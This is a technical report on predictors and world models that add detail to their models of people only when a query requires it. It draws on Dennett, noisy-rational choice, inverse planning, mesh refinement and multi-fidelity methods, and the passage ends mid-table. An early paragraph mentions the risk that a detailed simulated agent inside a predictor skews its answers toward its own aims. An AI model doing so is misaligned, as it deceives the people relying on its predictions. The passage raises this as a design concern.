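# World models that add detail to their models of agents only when a question requires it

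## Coarse and detailed ways to model an agent

A world model is the part of a system that represents how the world works, and the system uses it to answer questions. A query is a question to the world model plus any evidence supplied with it. Many queries are about people, and a world model can represent a person in more or less detail. A coarse agent model predicts a person's behavior from her goals, her beliefs and an assumption that she is roughly rational. A detailed agent model reproduces steps of her thinking, such as memory, attention and deliberation. A model's resolution is how much of her internal working it represents. Coarse models usually need less computation and answer most everyday queries well, so a system with limited computation might use them by default and replace one with a more detailed model, a step called refinement, only when a query requires it.

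Designers of AI systems want to know whether a predictor contains detailed simulations of agents because a simulated agent with its own aims might skew the predictor's answers to serve those aims. This risk matters for proposals such as Scientist AI, an AI designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might also have experiences, which would raise moral concerns.

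### Three stances

*True Believers* (Daniel Dennett, 1981) is a standard philosophical source for the idea that one system can be described in ways that take more or less work to use. It distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the predictor works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. The predictor can ignore what the thing is for but very little else, so this strategy is seldom practical for anything complicated. From the design stance, the predictor assumes that the thing will work as designed and ignores its materials. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, the design no longer helps and the predictor has to go back to physics.

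A predictor who takes the intentional stance also ignores the mechanism. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett's default rule is to assume that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a separate explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone believes a false rumour because she correctly believes that a sensible friend told it to her.

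Dennett illustrates how much calculation a coarse model can avoid with a contest between a human and a Martian who can track every particle. Both overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. She learns that someone is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction but has to calculate details such as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away.

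Dennett acknowledges that the stance has limits. People forget, tire and deceive themselves, and he thinks that in some of these cases there is no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has. A predictor may still have to forecast what that person will do next.

### Noisy rationality and inverse planning

Researchers who turn the intentional stance into mathematics mostly use one formula. Take Alice, who walks to the station each weekday morning and catches the 8:34 train to work from platform 2. On a given day she could take the bus instead. The probability that she takes action *a*, given her goal *g* and her beliefs *b*, is

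P(a | g, b) = exp(β · U(a; g, b)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′; g, b))

where U(a; g, b) is the utility of the action: how well she can expect it to serve her goal if her beliefs are right. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, so that the probabilities add up to one. The literature calls this Boltzmann rationality, softmax choice or noisy rationality.

The parameter β sets how closely an agent's choices follow utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the agent chooses at random when β is zero and always takes the best option as β goes to infinity. Suppose utility is minutes saved, and the train saves Alice ten minutes compared with the bus. With β at 0.2 per minute, the odds favour the train by e² to 1, a probability of about 88%. With β at 0.02 the probability is only 55%, and with β at 1 she almost never takes the bus.

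These values are meaningful only relative to the scale of utility. If the predictor measures utility in seconds instead of minutes and divides β by sixty, every prediction stays the same. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) makes the general point that choices reveal only the product of β and the utility scale. It also sets out when the exponential form is justified. One condition is that the relative odds of two options must not depend on which other options are available. Near-duplicate options violate this condition. If Alice is indifferent between the train and the bus, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If the company then runs two identical buses, the formula gives each of the three vehicles one third, so Alice's predicted probability of taking a bus rises to two thirds even though her preferences haven't changed. One way to fix this is to group similar options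 and apply the formula within each group.

A more serious weakness for predicting people is that the formula treats every departure from the best action as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises this problem for training AI systems on human preferences, which usually uses a single β for all the feedback, and proposes varying β with how reliable each judgement is likely to be. But if Alice misreads the timetable in the same way every Monday, using a different β for Mondays will only make her predicted actions more random, without predicting that particular mistake.

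The formula runs from goals to actions. Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, runs it in reverse, and this is inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, state it as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

Suppose a stranger sees Alice leave home and thinks it equally likely that she is heading for the station or for a café. At the first fork she turns left, which is ten minutes quicker than turning right if she is going to the station and ten minutes slower if she is going to the café. With β at 0.2, the probability of the station rises from 50% to 88%, and a second such turn raises it to 98%. With β at 0.02, the same two turns raise it only to 60%, because a very noisy walker's choices are weak evidence of her goal. To predict her next move,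 the stranger averages the forecasts for the two goals, weighting each by the probability of that goal.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen participants watched dots move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated, at pauses, which goal each dot was pursuing. When a dot walked around a wall even though a gap in it led straight to goal B, participants lowered their ratings of B before the dot had come near any goal. The inverse-planning model also rated B less likely, because an agent heading for B would have used the gap. The best-fitting version of the model let the agent change its goal along the way. Otherwise, the model can explain a detour only by lowering β, and a low β fits most paths moderately well but none closely.

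Their model did not represent beliefs separately. They assumed that the agent saw the whole maze, so its beliefs matched the environment. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the fuller version, in which the agent acts on what it believes about the world and the observer infers the agent's goal and beliefs together.

### Simulating the thinking step by step

Noisy rationality describes what an agent tends to choose but not how she arrives at the choice. A detailed model also describes that process. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents one for planning. The simulated agent first draws a random limit on how many situations it may examine. It then searches ahead, favouring moves that look promising but ranking them imperfectly, and stops when it reaches the limit. It carries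 out the partial plan and then plans again from its new position. At any step it may also take an action it did not intend. In a version for word puzzles, it can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, spelling "paer" instead of "pear".

In one experiment the agent had to collect one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, using single-use keys. In one sequence it used a key on the first door toward the red gem and could then no longer reach that gem. Human observers saw at once that it wanted the red gem, and the step-by-step model inferred the same goal. The noisy-rational model switched to favouring the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key, because an agent that plans perfectly and only occasionally slips would be unlikely to waste the key. Across all sixteen sequences the step-by-step model's inferences correlated with human judgements at 0.87.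 The experiment compared the models with what onlookers believed about the agent's goal, so the result bears more directly on how people understand mistakes than on how well anyone can predict them. The step-by-step model also covers only planning, and a full simulation of Alice would need memory and attention as well.

A coarse model of an agent can still require a lot of computation. The noisy-rational model in this experiment had to compute the value of every state of the puzzle before it could assign any probabilities. This takes very little computation when the best action is obvious, as it is on Alice's commute. In a hard puzzle, imitating someone who looks three moves ahead may take less computation than finding the best move.

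A predictor can sometimes model another agent in detail by running its own decision-making on pretend inputs, instead of building a model from scratch. *Towards A Theory-Of-Mind-Inspired Generic Decision-Making Framework* (Polceanu and Buche, 2014) contrasts this approach with reasoning about others through a folk theory of the mind. Using one's own decision-making works well for agents like oneself and gets harder as the differences grow.

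### Alice at four resolutions

The simplest model of Alice records only a habit, such as that she is on platform 2 at 8:30 on weekdays. It can predict where she will be at 8:30 tomorrow, which statistics about commuters in general can't do. But it doesn't include her goal, so it wrongly predicts that she will be on platform 2 during a rail strike.

The next level up gives Alice a goal, being at work by nine, and combines it with facts that she and the predictor both know. The strike has been widely reported, and the bus is running but the trains are not, so the predictor expects her to take the bus. It plans on her behalf using its own picture of the world, without keeping a separate list of her beliefs. This is much as Dennett's default rule recommends, and Dennett guesses that the rule covers about nine-tenths of what a person believes.

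Then the railway moves the 8:34 to platform 5 and puts up a notice, which Alice misses. A predictor that lends her its own facts will put her on platform 5. The right answer requires a goal plus her own beliefs, one of them false: she goes to platform 2, waits, sees her train pull in across the tracks and runs. *Who Knows What* (2026) picks out this kind of case, in which an action is rational under a belief that differs from the facts, as the one where modelling beliefs is particularly relevant. (Keeping track of what someone knows may be a cheaper task than keeping track of what she believes.)

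Finally, Alice gets a letter from her employer that might announce a promotion or a dismissal. Her goals and earlier beliefs are not enough to predict whether she will resign, because that depends on how she interprets the letter. A belief model would need that interpretation as an input. A simulation of her deliberation might have her skim the letter on a crowded train, fix on one cold phrase, remember a colleague who lost her job after a similar letter, and consider only two options. If she had read it at home after dinner, she might have remembered something else.

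| Query | Habit | Goal and shared facts | Goal and own beliefs | Simulated deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is she at 8:30 on an ordinary day? | Platform 2 | Platform 2 | Platform 2 | Platform 2 |
| Where is she during a strike she has heard about? | Platform 2 (wrong) | On the bus | On the bus | On the bus |
| What does she do after missing the notice? | Platform 2, with nothing on what follows | Platform 5 (wrong) | Platform 2, then a run to platform 5 | The same |
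| Does the ambiguous letter make her resign? | No answer | A guess | A guess for each reading | Odds that depend on what she notices and recalls |

### When the cheapest description has no goals in it

A description of the habit mentions neither goals nor beliefs, so it is not an intentional description. Descriptions of this kind may cover much of social life. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) asked 2,962 Americans what share of their past week's interactions had involved the other person acting automatically, as if from a script. The answers averaged 44.5% but clustered around 30% and 70%. These are recalled impressions, so they don't measure how often the other person really was acting automatically. Ullman and Bass argue that there are no goals or beliefs to infer when behaviour is scripted, and that standard models of mind-reading leave such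 behaviour out.

A script can also be a better predictor. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short Python programs to reproduce an agent's observed moves, then weighted the programs by how well they fitted. In a grid world and a simulated household, this method predicted actions better than one that inferred goals and beliefs. The programs take time to write, but then need little compute to run for any number of steps. The grid world favoured scripts, though, because its artificial agents followed ten hand-written programs and its human players acted out the same ten routines. Even there, people anticipated goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, much better than the programs did. The household is stronger evidence because its agents were language models doing chores.

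Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. A "device" is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal plus the assumption that the system nearly always takes the best action for it. Each kind starts with probability one half, and after some behaviour Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

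where each M is the probability that the whole family of such descriptions assigned to the behaviour. Three examples from Dennett show how the answer varies. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" leaves its parabolic path unexplained. A thermostat is on the borderline. For the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

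A predictor with limited computation has to consider how much computation a description requires as well as how short it is. "It wants to win" is only four words long, but turning it into a move takes a lot of computation, which the scheme of Orseau and colleagues doesn't count against agent descriptions. They notice the imbalance when they start penalizing devices for running time, and they compensate with a heavier penalty on goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle, since one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. A predictor can choose between two descriptions of Alice without settling that question, by comparing how well they predict her, how long they are, and how much computation they require.

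The noisy-rationality formula can also include habit. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) multiplies each exponential by a prior weight for the action and interprets β as the agent's capacity to process information. When β falls to zero, only the prior weights affect the choice, so the agent does what she usually does instead of choosing at random, as she would in the plain formula.

### Resolution, accuracy and confidence

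A model with higher resolution represents more of what goes on inside the agent, but its predictions aren't necessarily more accurate. On the morning of the missed notice, the habit model predicts the correct platform for Alice, while the richer model with a goal and shared facts predicts the wrong one. Alanqary and colleagues found that when the agent's only mistakes were slips of action, their step-by-step model matched human judgements slightly less well than models that included only noise. A simulation of Alice reading her letter could be far less accurate if it gave her the wrong memories.

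Confidence is how strongly a model favours one answer, and a coarse model can also have high confidence. Dennett observes that the intentional stance cannot predict exactly what a stock trader will buy, but it can support great confidence that the trader will not buy utilities today. Conversely, Alice might resign in half the runs of a faithful simulation of her deliberation and stay in the other half, in which case the right probability of her resigning would be 50%.

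A precise question does not always need a detailed model. One of Ullman and Bass's respondents needed only a script to predict the exact word a shop owner would say after each payment ("receipt?"). But answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether Alice resigns, may require simulating her reading the letter.

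## What adaptive resolution is, and how it works outside agent modelling

An adaptive-resolution model is one that refines only on demand. It has five parts:

1. A set of models of the same thing, ordered by cost. For Alice, they might run from her commuting habit up to a simulation of her deliberation.
2. A trigger, which is the signal that causes refinement.
3. A refinement step, which builds the more detailed model from whatever the system already knows or has already assumed.
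4. A rule for dropping detail that is no longer useful. Without one, the system carries more detail after every refinement.
5. A requirement that the models agree where they overlap. If the coarse model has put Alice on the 8:34, a detailed account of her morning can't leave her in bed.

Several other designs combine models that need little computation with models that need more, but lack some of these parts. A fixed hierarchy runs every level on every query, so it has no trigger and saves no computation on easy questions. It would run a detailed model of Alice even when the query was which platform she uses. An average over models also runs all of them, and weights each forecast by the probability that its model is right, as the stranger watching Alice walk did with the forecasts for the station and the café. Averaging handles uncertainty about which model is right, whereas refinement is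 for when computation is limited.

Amortisation means learning a fast, direct mapping from question to answer that replaces a slow computation. For example, after simulating thousands of people reading letters from their employers, a predictor could train a network to map a letter directly to a probability of resigning, and then stop simulating. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2018), in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization*, note that when a fast engineering model replaces a slow one altogether, the accuracy of the result depends on the fast model alone. The methods they survey keep the slow model and return to it. An amortised mapping can therefore be the fastest level of an adaptive system, as long as the system can still run the computation that the mapping replaced.

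### Mesh refinement

Adaptive mesh refinement has all five parts. *Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Hyperbolic Partial Differential Equations* (Berger and Oliger, 1984) describes a version for equations that govern waves and flows. A computer solves such an equation approximately by storing values at grid points and advancing them in small time steps. In two dimensions, making the grid spacing and the time step four times smaller multiplies the work by 64. A uniformly fine grid wastes most of that work, because the solution is often smooth over most of the region and changes abruptly in only a few places, such as at a shock wave.

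Their program lays a coarse grid over the whole region and keeps it there throughout. Where the coarse grid is too inaccurate, the program overlays a finer one, which can carry still finer grids of its own. To find those places, it advances the solution twice from the same starting point: once by two ordinary steps, and once by a single giant step with double the spacing and double the time step. If one ordinary step makes an error τ, two of them make an error of about 2τ. For a method of order q, the giant step makes an error of about 2^(q+1) · τ. Subtracting one result from the other gives an estimate of the error:

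τ ≈ (result of two ordinary steps − result of one giant step) / (2^(q+1) − 2)

For a second-order method the divisor is 6. If the ordinary steps give 10.0 at some point and the giant step gives 9.4, the error per step is about 0.1. The program can compute this without knowing the true solution, running a finer grid or having a formula for the method's error. The estimate assumes that the solution is smooth. At a shock it is inaccurate but probably large, so the program still refines in the right place.

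The program flags every point whose estimated error exceeds a tolerance, groups nearby flagged points, and fits a finer rectangular grid around each group, with a margin. It interpolates the new grid's starting values from the finest grid already there. Every few steps, it repeats the estimate and removes grids it no longer needs. A wider margin lets a shock travel further before the program has to check again, but adds more points to compute.

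Wherever a fine grid covers a coarse one, the program overwrites the coarse values with the fine ones each time the two grids reach the same simulated time. Berger and Oliger explain that without this step, the coarse solution would gradually smear out until the region no longer seemed to need refinement, so the coarse model's own errors would make the trigger fail. They add that bad coarse values would also spread to the edge of the fine grid and corrupt its solution. Overwriting also makes detail easy to drop, because the coarse grid already holds the refined result and the program only has to free the fine grid's memory.

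In one test, a cone-shaped bump circled the centre of a square. The adaptive program refined about 12% of the square and finished in 87 seconds with an error of 0.0098. A uniformly fine grid took 588 seconds and had an error of 0.0093. The coarse grid alone took 7 seconds, but its error was more than five times as large. The adaptive program spent about 9 of its 87 seconds on overhead, mostly estimating errors and placing grids. The time saved depends on how small the difficult regions are. In a harder test with interacting shocks, the program had to refine a large part of the whole area, and took 109 seconds against 155 for the fine grid.

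### Multi-fidelity estimation

Some problems need many runs of a model, such as estimating an average over uncertain inputs. Multi-fidelity methods divide those runs between a fast model and a slower, more accurate one. Peherstorfer and colleagues sort the methods by how they combine the two. In adaptation, results from the slow model correct the fast one as the computation proceeds. In fusion, both models run and the method merges their outputs. In filtering, the slow model runs only if the fast one seems inaccurate or its result makes an input worth checking. For example, a program looking for inputs that would explain a measurement can test each candidate on the fast model and run the slow model only on those that pass. Filtering is the closest to adaptive resolution because a test for each query determines whether the slow model runs.

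Fusion has no such trigger, but it shows how a cheap model can do most of the work without biasing the result. Giles (2013), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods*, gives a version with two models. Let P₀ be the cheap model's output and P₁ the costly model's. Then

E[P₁] = E[P₀] + E[P₁ − P₀]

where E stands for the average over all possible inputs. The corresponding estimate is

(1/N₀) Σ P₀ + (1/N₁) Σ (P₁ − P₀)

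The first sum runs over a large number of samples, N₀, and the second over a separate, much smaller set of N₁ samples. In the second sum, both models must receive the same random inputs, so that their outputs differ only because the models differ. The estimate is unbiased however poor the faster model is, because that model's average is added in the first sum and subtracted in the second.

A cheap model that is poor in the wrong way does make the estimate noisier. Let V₀ and V₁ be the variances of P₀ and P₁ − P₀, and let C₀ and C₁ be the costs of one sample of each. The estimate then has variance V₀/N₀ + V₁/N₁ and costs N₀C₀ + N₁C₁. For a fixed cost, the variance is smallest when

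N₁ / N₀ = √(V₁/C₁) / √(V₀/C₀)

Suppose a transport planner wants to know the average delay that a strike will cause commuters. A coarse model uses 1 unit of computation per commuter, and running a detailed simulation alongside it uses 100. Delays have a standard deviation of 10 minutes across commuters, but the difference between the two models' predictions has a standard deviation of only 2 minutes. The planner should run one detailed simulation for every fifty coarse ones. To reduce the standard error to half a minute, she needs 1,200 coarse runs and 24 detailed ones, which use 3,600 units in total. With detailed simulations alone, she would need about 400 runs and 40,000 units.

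The cheap model doesn't have to be accurate, but its output has to rise and fall with the costly model's. If it underestimated every delay by exactly a quarter of an hour, a single detailed run would reveal the correction. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the condition for the combination to beat the costly model alone. With one cheap model, whose output has correlation ρ with the costly output and whose cost is a fraction c of the costly model's, the condition is

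√(1 − ρ²) + √(c · ρ²) < 1

When one model takes 100 times as much compute as the other and their outputs have a correlation of 0.98, combining them reduces the variance of the estimate by about 91% compared with using the larger model alone on the same compute budget. With a correlation of 0.1, combining them gives a slightly higher variance than using the larger model alone.

The method works less well on yes-or-no questions. Giles discusses financial contracts that pay a fixed sum if a price ends above a certain level. When the coarse and fine simulations end on opposite sides of that level, they differ by the whole payment, however close the two prices are. The variance of the difference therefore falls more slowly as the models improve, so the estimate needs more runs of the fine simulations. Whether a commuter resigns is also a yes-or-no question. The formula estimates averages, so it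 can give the proportion of commuters who will resign but not whether Alice will be one of them.

### Adding objects just in time

People seem to use something like adaptive resolution when they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that a person planning a route forms a construal, a simplified version of the problem that leaves out some of its parts. Their account, value-guided construal, gives each construal c a value:

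VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the best plan for the simplified problem, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of items in the construal. An obstacle is worth including if leaving it out would lead to a bad enough plan.

They tested the account with mazes on a screen. In the first experiment, 161 participants steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Participants tended to report more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the account, they should include. The account also predicted what participants remembered of other mazes, which had obstacles that were far from the best path but highly relevant to planning it.

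Value-guided construal specifies which items belong in a good construal but not how anyone finds it. Ho and colleagues computed the answer by trying every subset of the obstacles, which means 128 subsets for seven obstacles, and warned against reading this as a model of what people do. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that scoring the subsets exactly takes more work than planning with every obstacle from the start. They propose a process that never scores subsets. Their Just in Time model begins with only the moving object, the goal and any features common to all the scenes. It then repeats four steps:

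1. Simulate: advance the imagined motion by one step, through a scene that contains only the objects represented so far.
2. Look ahead: check the real scene for anything close to the simulated object or in the way of its next move.
3. Encode: add any such object to the representation. In a maze, also plan a new route around it.
4. Forget: drop some objects at random, favouring those that have not mattered for a while.

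In a maze where two walls cross the straight line to the goal, the model starts along that line as if there were no walls. When it reaches the first wall, it adds that wall to its representation and plans a route around it. It adds the second wall only if the new route runs into it, and it never represents walls elsewhere in the maze. The levels of detail stay consistent because the model copies each object's position from the screen instead of inferring it.

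Chen and colleagues compared the two accounts on the maze data that Ho and colleagues had collected. In two process-tracing experiments, the screen hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the mouse movements showed which obstacles people consulted while planning. In one of these experiments, the correlation between predictions and people's behaviour was 0.88 for the Just in Time model and 0.65 for value-guided construal. The two accounts' correlations were much closer in the memory tests, at 0.95 and 0.93 in one of them.

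They therefore built an experiment in which the two accounts predict different results. Fifty participants predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles, and then tried to recall where particular obstacles had been. Some obstacles lay in the ball's way, but the ball would have reached the same bucket without them. Value-guided construal predicts that people won't represent these, while the Just in Time model predicts good memory for them because the ball hits them in every simulation. The ball had only about an even chance of hitting other obstacles, but a hit would change the bucket. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for these than the Just in Time model does. Participants' recall correlated with the Just in Time model at 0.84 and with value-guided construal at −0.65. The negative correlation comes from scenes chosen to make the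 accounts disagree. In an earlier version of the ball task without that selection, the correlation was 0.82 for value-guided construal and 0.87 for the Just in Time model.

The Just in Time trigger checks only the surroundings of the current simulated position, so it can't respond to an object that matters only on a path the model doesn't simulate. Suppose two routes to the goal look equally short, and a wall blocks the left one near its end. Value-guided construal always includes the wall, because a planner who ignored it might choose the left route. The Just in Time model includes the wall only on runs that happen to go left. Its other runs reach the goal without representing the wall, which is enough to find a way to the goal but not to determine whether the left route is open.

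Mazes are also an easy case, because an object left out of the model can only block a route. The model at first treats some blocked routes as open, then corrects this when the simulation runs into a wall. If the missing object were a door that opened a shortcut, nothing in the simulation would lead to it. Predictions about people can fail in the same way. A coarse model that puts Alice on the bus during the strike may never reach the point where a neighbour's offer of a lift would matter.

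### Detail that a predictor has to infer or invent

In the experiments that Chen and colleagues analysed, the missing detail was always available to look up. The scenes stayed still, and objects affected each other only at close range. A person's thoughts, however, are hidden and change as she thinks, and something a colleague said years ago can affect what she decides today. If a simulation of Alice depends on what she remembered as she read her employer's letter, the predictor can't look the memory up. It has to infer the memory from evidence or invent one that fits.

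*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer one kind of hidden detail, what a person attends to, by running value-guided construal in reverse. It uses the person's behaviour to estimate which parts of the situation she took into account. If a driver pulls out to overtake and nearly hits a car in the passing lane, she may have planned with a construal that included only the car she was overtaking. But behaviour often fits several explanations, and a predictor has to choose among them to simulate what the driver does next.

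Video games that let players wander through a city raise the same problem, because the city may have thousands of pedestrians, far more than the game can simulate in full. One common method is to make each pedestrian turn at random at every junction, which looks natural until a player follows one. Sunshine-Hill and Badler (2010), in *Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation*, instead give each pedestrian very little information at first. They add a destination and a history only when the player's actions require it, such as following the pedestrian or blocking their way. They call these added details an alibi.

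An alibi must fit everything that the player has already seen. It must also be a fair sample, meaning that the program draws each possible story with the probability it would have had in a full simulation, given what the player saw. If the program always chose the likeliest story, a player who questioned everyone on a street might find them all going to the same supermarket. For a pedestrian walking along a stretch of pavement s, the probability that she came from i and is going to j is

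P(i, j | s) = P(i, j, s) / P(s)

People in this simulated city always take the shortest path, so the probability is zero unless the stretch of pavement s lies on the shortest path from place i to place j. The test city had about 400 destinations and 1,200 stretches of pavement, so a complete table of these probabilities would have needed about 190 million entries. The program avoids building the table by starting with one pair of places, repeatedly proposing nearby alternatives, and accepting or rejecting each based on how its probability compares with the current pair's. Generating an alibi took about 9 milliseconds, and working out how many pedestrians to put in a newly visible area took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

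The program can't delete a pedestrian as soon as she leaves the player's view, because the player might turn round. It stores everyone in a street for at least as long as it would take all of them to walk away and others to replace them. It can save computation by freezing them while they are out of view and moving them forward in one jump if the player comes back.

A predictor that adds detail to Alice has to condition on the evidence in the same way. Suppose its records show that she went to platform 2 on the morning when the 8:34 moved to platform 5, and it later has to predict whether she had read the notice. Say that 80% of commuters read such notices, and that 5% of those who read one still go to the old platform out of habit, compared with 95% of those who don't. Given where Alice went, the probability that she had read it is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A simulation of her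 morning that ignored this evidence would have her read the notice four times out of five, and would usually send her to platform 5, contradicting the records.

Sunshine-Hill and Badler could compute fair samples because their full simulation contained every rule for how pedestrians chose where to go. They showed that the alibis closely matched the probabilities in that simulation, but they did not report a test with players. A predictor of real people must learn such rules from data. An alibi also supplies only a pedestrian's goals and history, not the steps of their thinking.

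Real people also differ from game characters in that an earlier forecast about them can be wrong, while whatever the player has seen of a character is settled. If a detailed simulation contradicts a forecast about the real Alice, the predictor may need to change the forecast. It has less freedom when it simulates one possible course of events, such as Alice's next month, because any detail added later must fit what has already happened in that simulation.

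Equilibria Research's *Adaptive Resolution Modelling* (2026) proposes simulating whole populations by treating groups as single units most of the time and tracking individuals only near a critical transition, such as the point at which a rumour can spread through the whole population. Individual differences average out well below that point, but near it the outcome can depend on whether one well-connected person passes the rumour on. In a random network where everyone has ten contacts, the transition comes when about one link in nine is active. The system would switch to tracking individuals when measures of connectedness rose above an upper threshold and return to groups when they fell below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds would stop it from switching back and forth when a measure hovered around either one.

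The proposal states the agreement requirement as an equation, which in simplified notation is

E[φ(X_t) | Y₀] ≈ Y_t

X_t is the state of all the individuals at time t, φ adds the individuals up into groups, and Y is the state of the coarse model. If both models start from the same coarse state, adding up the detailed model's results into groups and averaging over the individual details should give the coarse forecast.

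To refine a group into individuals, the system has to invent a population that matches the group's totals, and many different populations will. Near a transition, these populations lead to different outcomes, so the system would be inventing detail when the result is most sensitive to it. A single invented population would give a precise but arbitrary answer, so the system would need to run many and report the spread. Equilibria Research suggests maximum-entropy methods, which assume as little as possible beyond the known totals, but leaves open how much computation they would take and how to keep the invented populations consistent with the dynamics. It reports no test of the framework.

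### Agent models have no error bounds

Mesh refinement can rely on a theory of numerical error. The equation being solved determines the right answer, solutions on finer grids approach that answer under known conditions, and doubling the grid spacing and time step multiplies the error of a step by a known factor. Nobody has a comparable rule for models of people that would relate, for example, the error of a model of Alice's beliefs to the error of a simulation of her deliberation. A more detailed model of a person may also be no more accurate than a simpler one.

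Comparing two models of Alice still gives some information. On the morning of the missed notice, the habit model and the model with a goal and shared facts disagreed about her platform, which would have been a good reason to refine. Agreement is weaker evidence. If Alice forgets her wallet one morning and turns back, both models wrongly predict platform 2. The giant-step comparison in mesh refinement has a similar limit, since it detects errors from the grid but not errors in the equation, although physicists often have good independent reasons to trust the equation.

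Multi-fidelity methods offer guarantees only relative to the detailed model, which Peherstorfer and colleagues define as one that is accurate enough for the task. The transport planner's 24 detailed simulations make her result an estimate of the average that the detailed model would give. If that model gets commuters' memories wrong in a way that changes their delays, her estimate will contain the same mistake.

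A trigger can be useful even without an error bound. At a shock, Berger and Oliger's estimate gets the size of the error wrong but still puts the fine grids where they are needed. Similarly, a trigger for Alice would need to give a higher value for the ambiguous letter than for an ordinary commute. It could then direct computation to the harder query, but it couldn't guarantee that the refined answer was within any given distance of the truth.

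## When added detail is worth its cost

A trigger that directs computation to harder queries is useful only if the better answers are worth more than the computation they take. To compare the two, a system must measure accuracy and computation in the same unit. It can then estimate whether one more step is worthwhile on the current query, or which overall procedure does best across all the queries it is likely to receive. A procedure is resource-rational if it best balances accuracy against its use of limited computation.

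### The value of one more computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of a program's reasoning as an action with its own benefit and cost. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the account in their book *Do the Right Thing*. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a computation S is

V(S) = E[U(a_S) − U(a)] − TC(|S|)

Here a is the action that looks best before the computation S, and a_S is the one that looks best after it. U is the utility of an action, given everything the system knows after S. E is the average over S's possible results, weighted by how likely each seems beforehand. |S| is the time that S takes, and TC is the cost of that time. If no possible result of S would change the choice of action, its benefit is zero and only the time cost remains.

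Suppose Alice's manager has sent her the ambiguous letter and must decide whether to advertise her job. Advertising costs £400. If she resigns and he hasn't advertised, the disruption costs £1,000. A coarse model puts her chance of resigning at 30%, so not advertising has an expected cost of £300 and is the better choice. Simulating her deliberation would move the forecast to either 50% or 10%, which seem equally likely. At 50%, not advertising would have an expected cost of £500, so he would advertise and save £100 on average. At 10%, he still wouldn't advertise, so the simulation would save him nothing. The simulation is therefore worth running if it costs less than £50. If it could only move the forecast to 35% or 25%, it would be worthless to him, because he should advertise only when the probability is above 40%. It would still have some value to a forecaster who is scored on the probability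 itself.

Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, applies the idea to the board game Othello. The expected benefit of examining a move other than the current favourite is

∫ p(x) · (x − v) dx, taken from v to ∞

where v is the value of the current favourite and p(x) is the probability density of each value x that the other move might turn out to have. The integral starts at v because lower values leave the choice unchanged. The program keeps taking the step with the highest net value until no step has a positive one, and then plays. It won six of eight games against a standard search that looked six moves ahead, and examined about one position for every sixty that its opponent did. Eight games is a small sample, and counting positions leaves out the work of estimating which ones to examine.

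### The best procedure across many queries

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same trade-off to whole procedures. Their subject is human thinking, and they define the best procedure for a situation as

h* = argmax over h in H of ( E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] )

H is the set of all procedures that the person's brain can execute, and u(result) is the utility of the judgement or decision a procedure leads to. The procedure's cost depends on how long it runs (t_h), how much of the brain's resources it uses (ρ), and how much those resources would have been worth elsewhere (λ).

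Lieder and Griffiths offer this as a way to generate hypotheses about the mind. A researcher specifies a problem and the operations available for solving it, derives the best procedure, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions. They think it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Someone designing a predictor can instead use the formula as a standard for comparing policies about when to add detail.

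Suppose we measure a predictor's losses in bits, relative to the answers of its detailed model. Losing 1 bit means giving the actual outcome half the probability the detailed model would have given it, and losing 0.01 bits means giving it about 99.3% of that probability. On average, the coarse model loses 0.01 bits on a routine query and 1 bit on a hard one, and 5% of queries are hard. Avoiding one run of the detailed model is worth a loss of up to 0.198 bits.

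If the predictor never refines, its expected loss per query is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595 bits. If it always refines, its expected loss is 0.198 bits, over three times as much. A perfect trigger, which fires on every hard query and no routine ones, reduces the loss to 0.0194 bits. The table also includes two imperfect triggers.

| Policy | Loss on a routine query | Loss on a hard query | Expected loss per query |
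|---|---|---|---|
| Never refine | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0595 |
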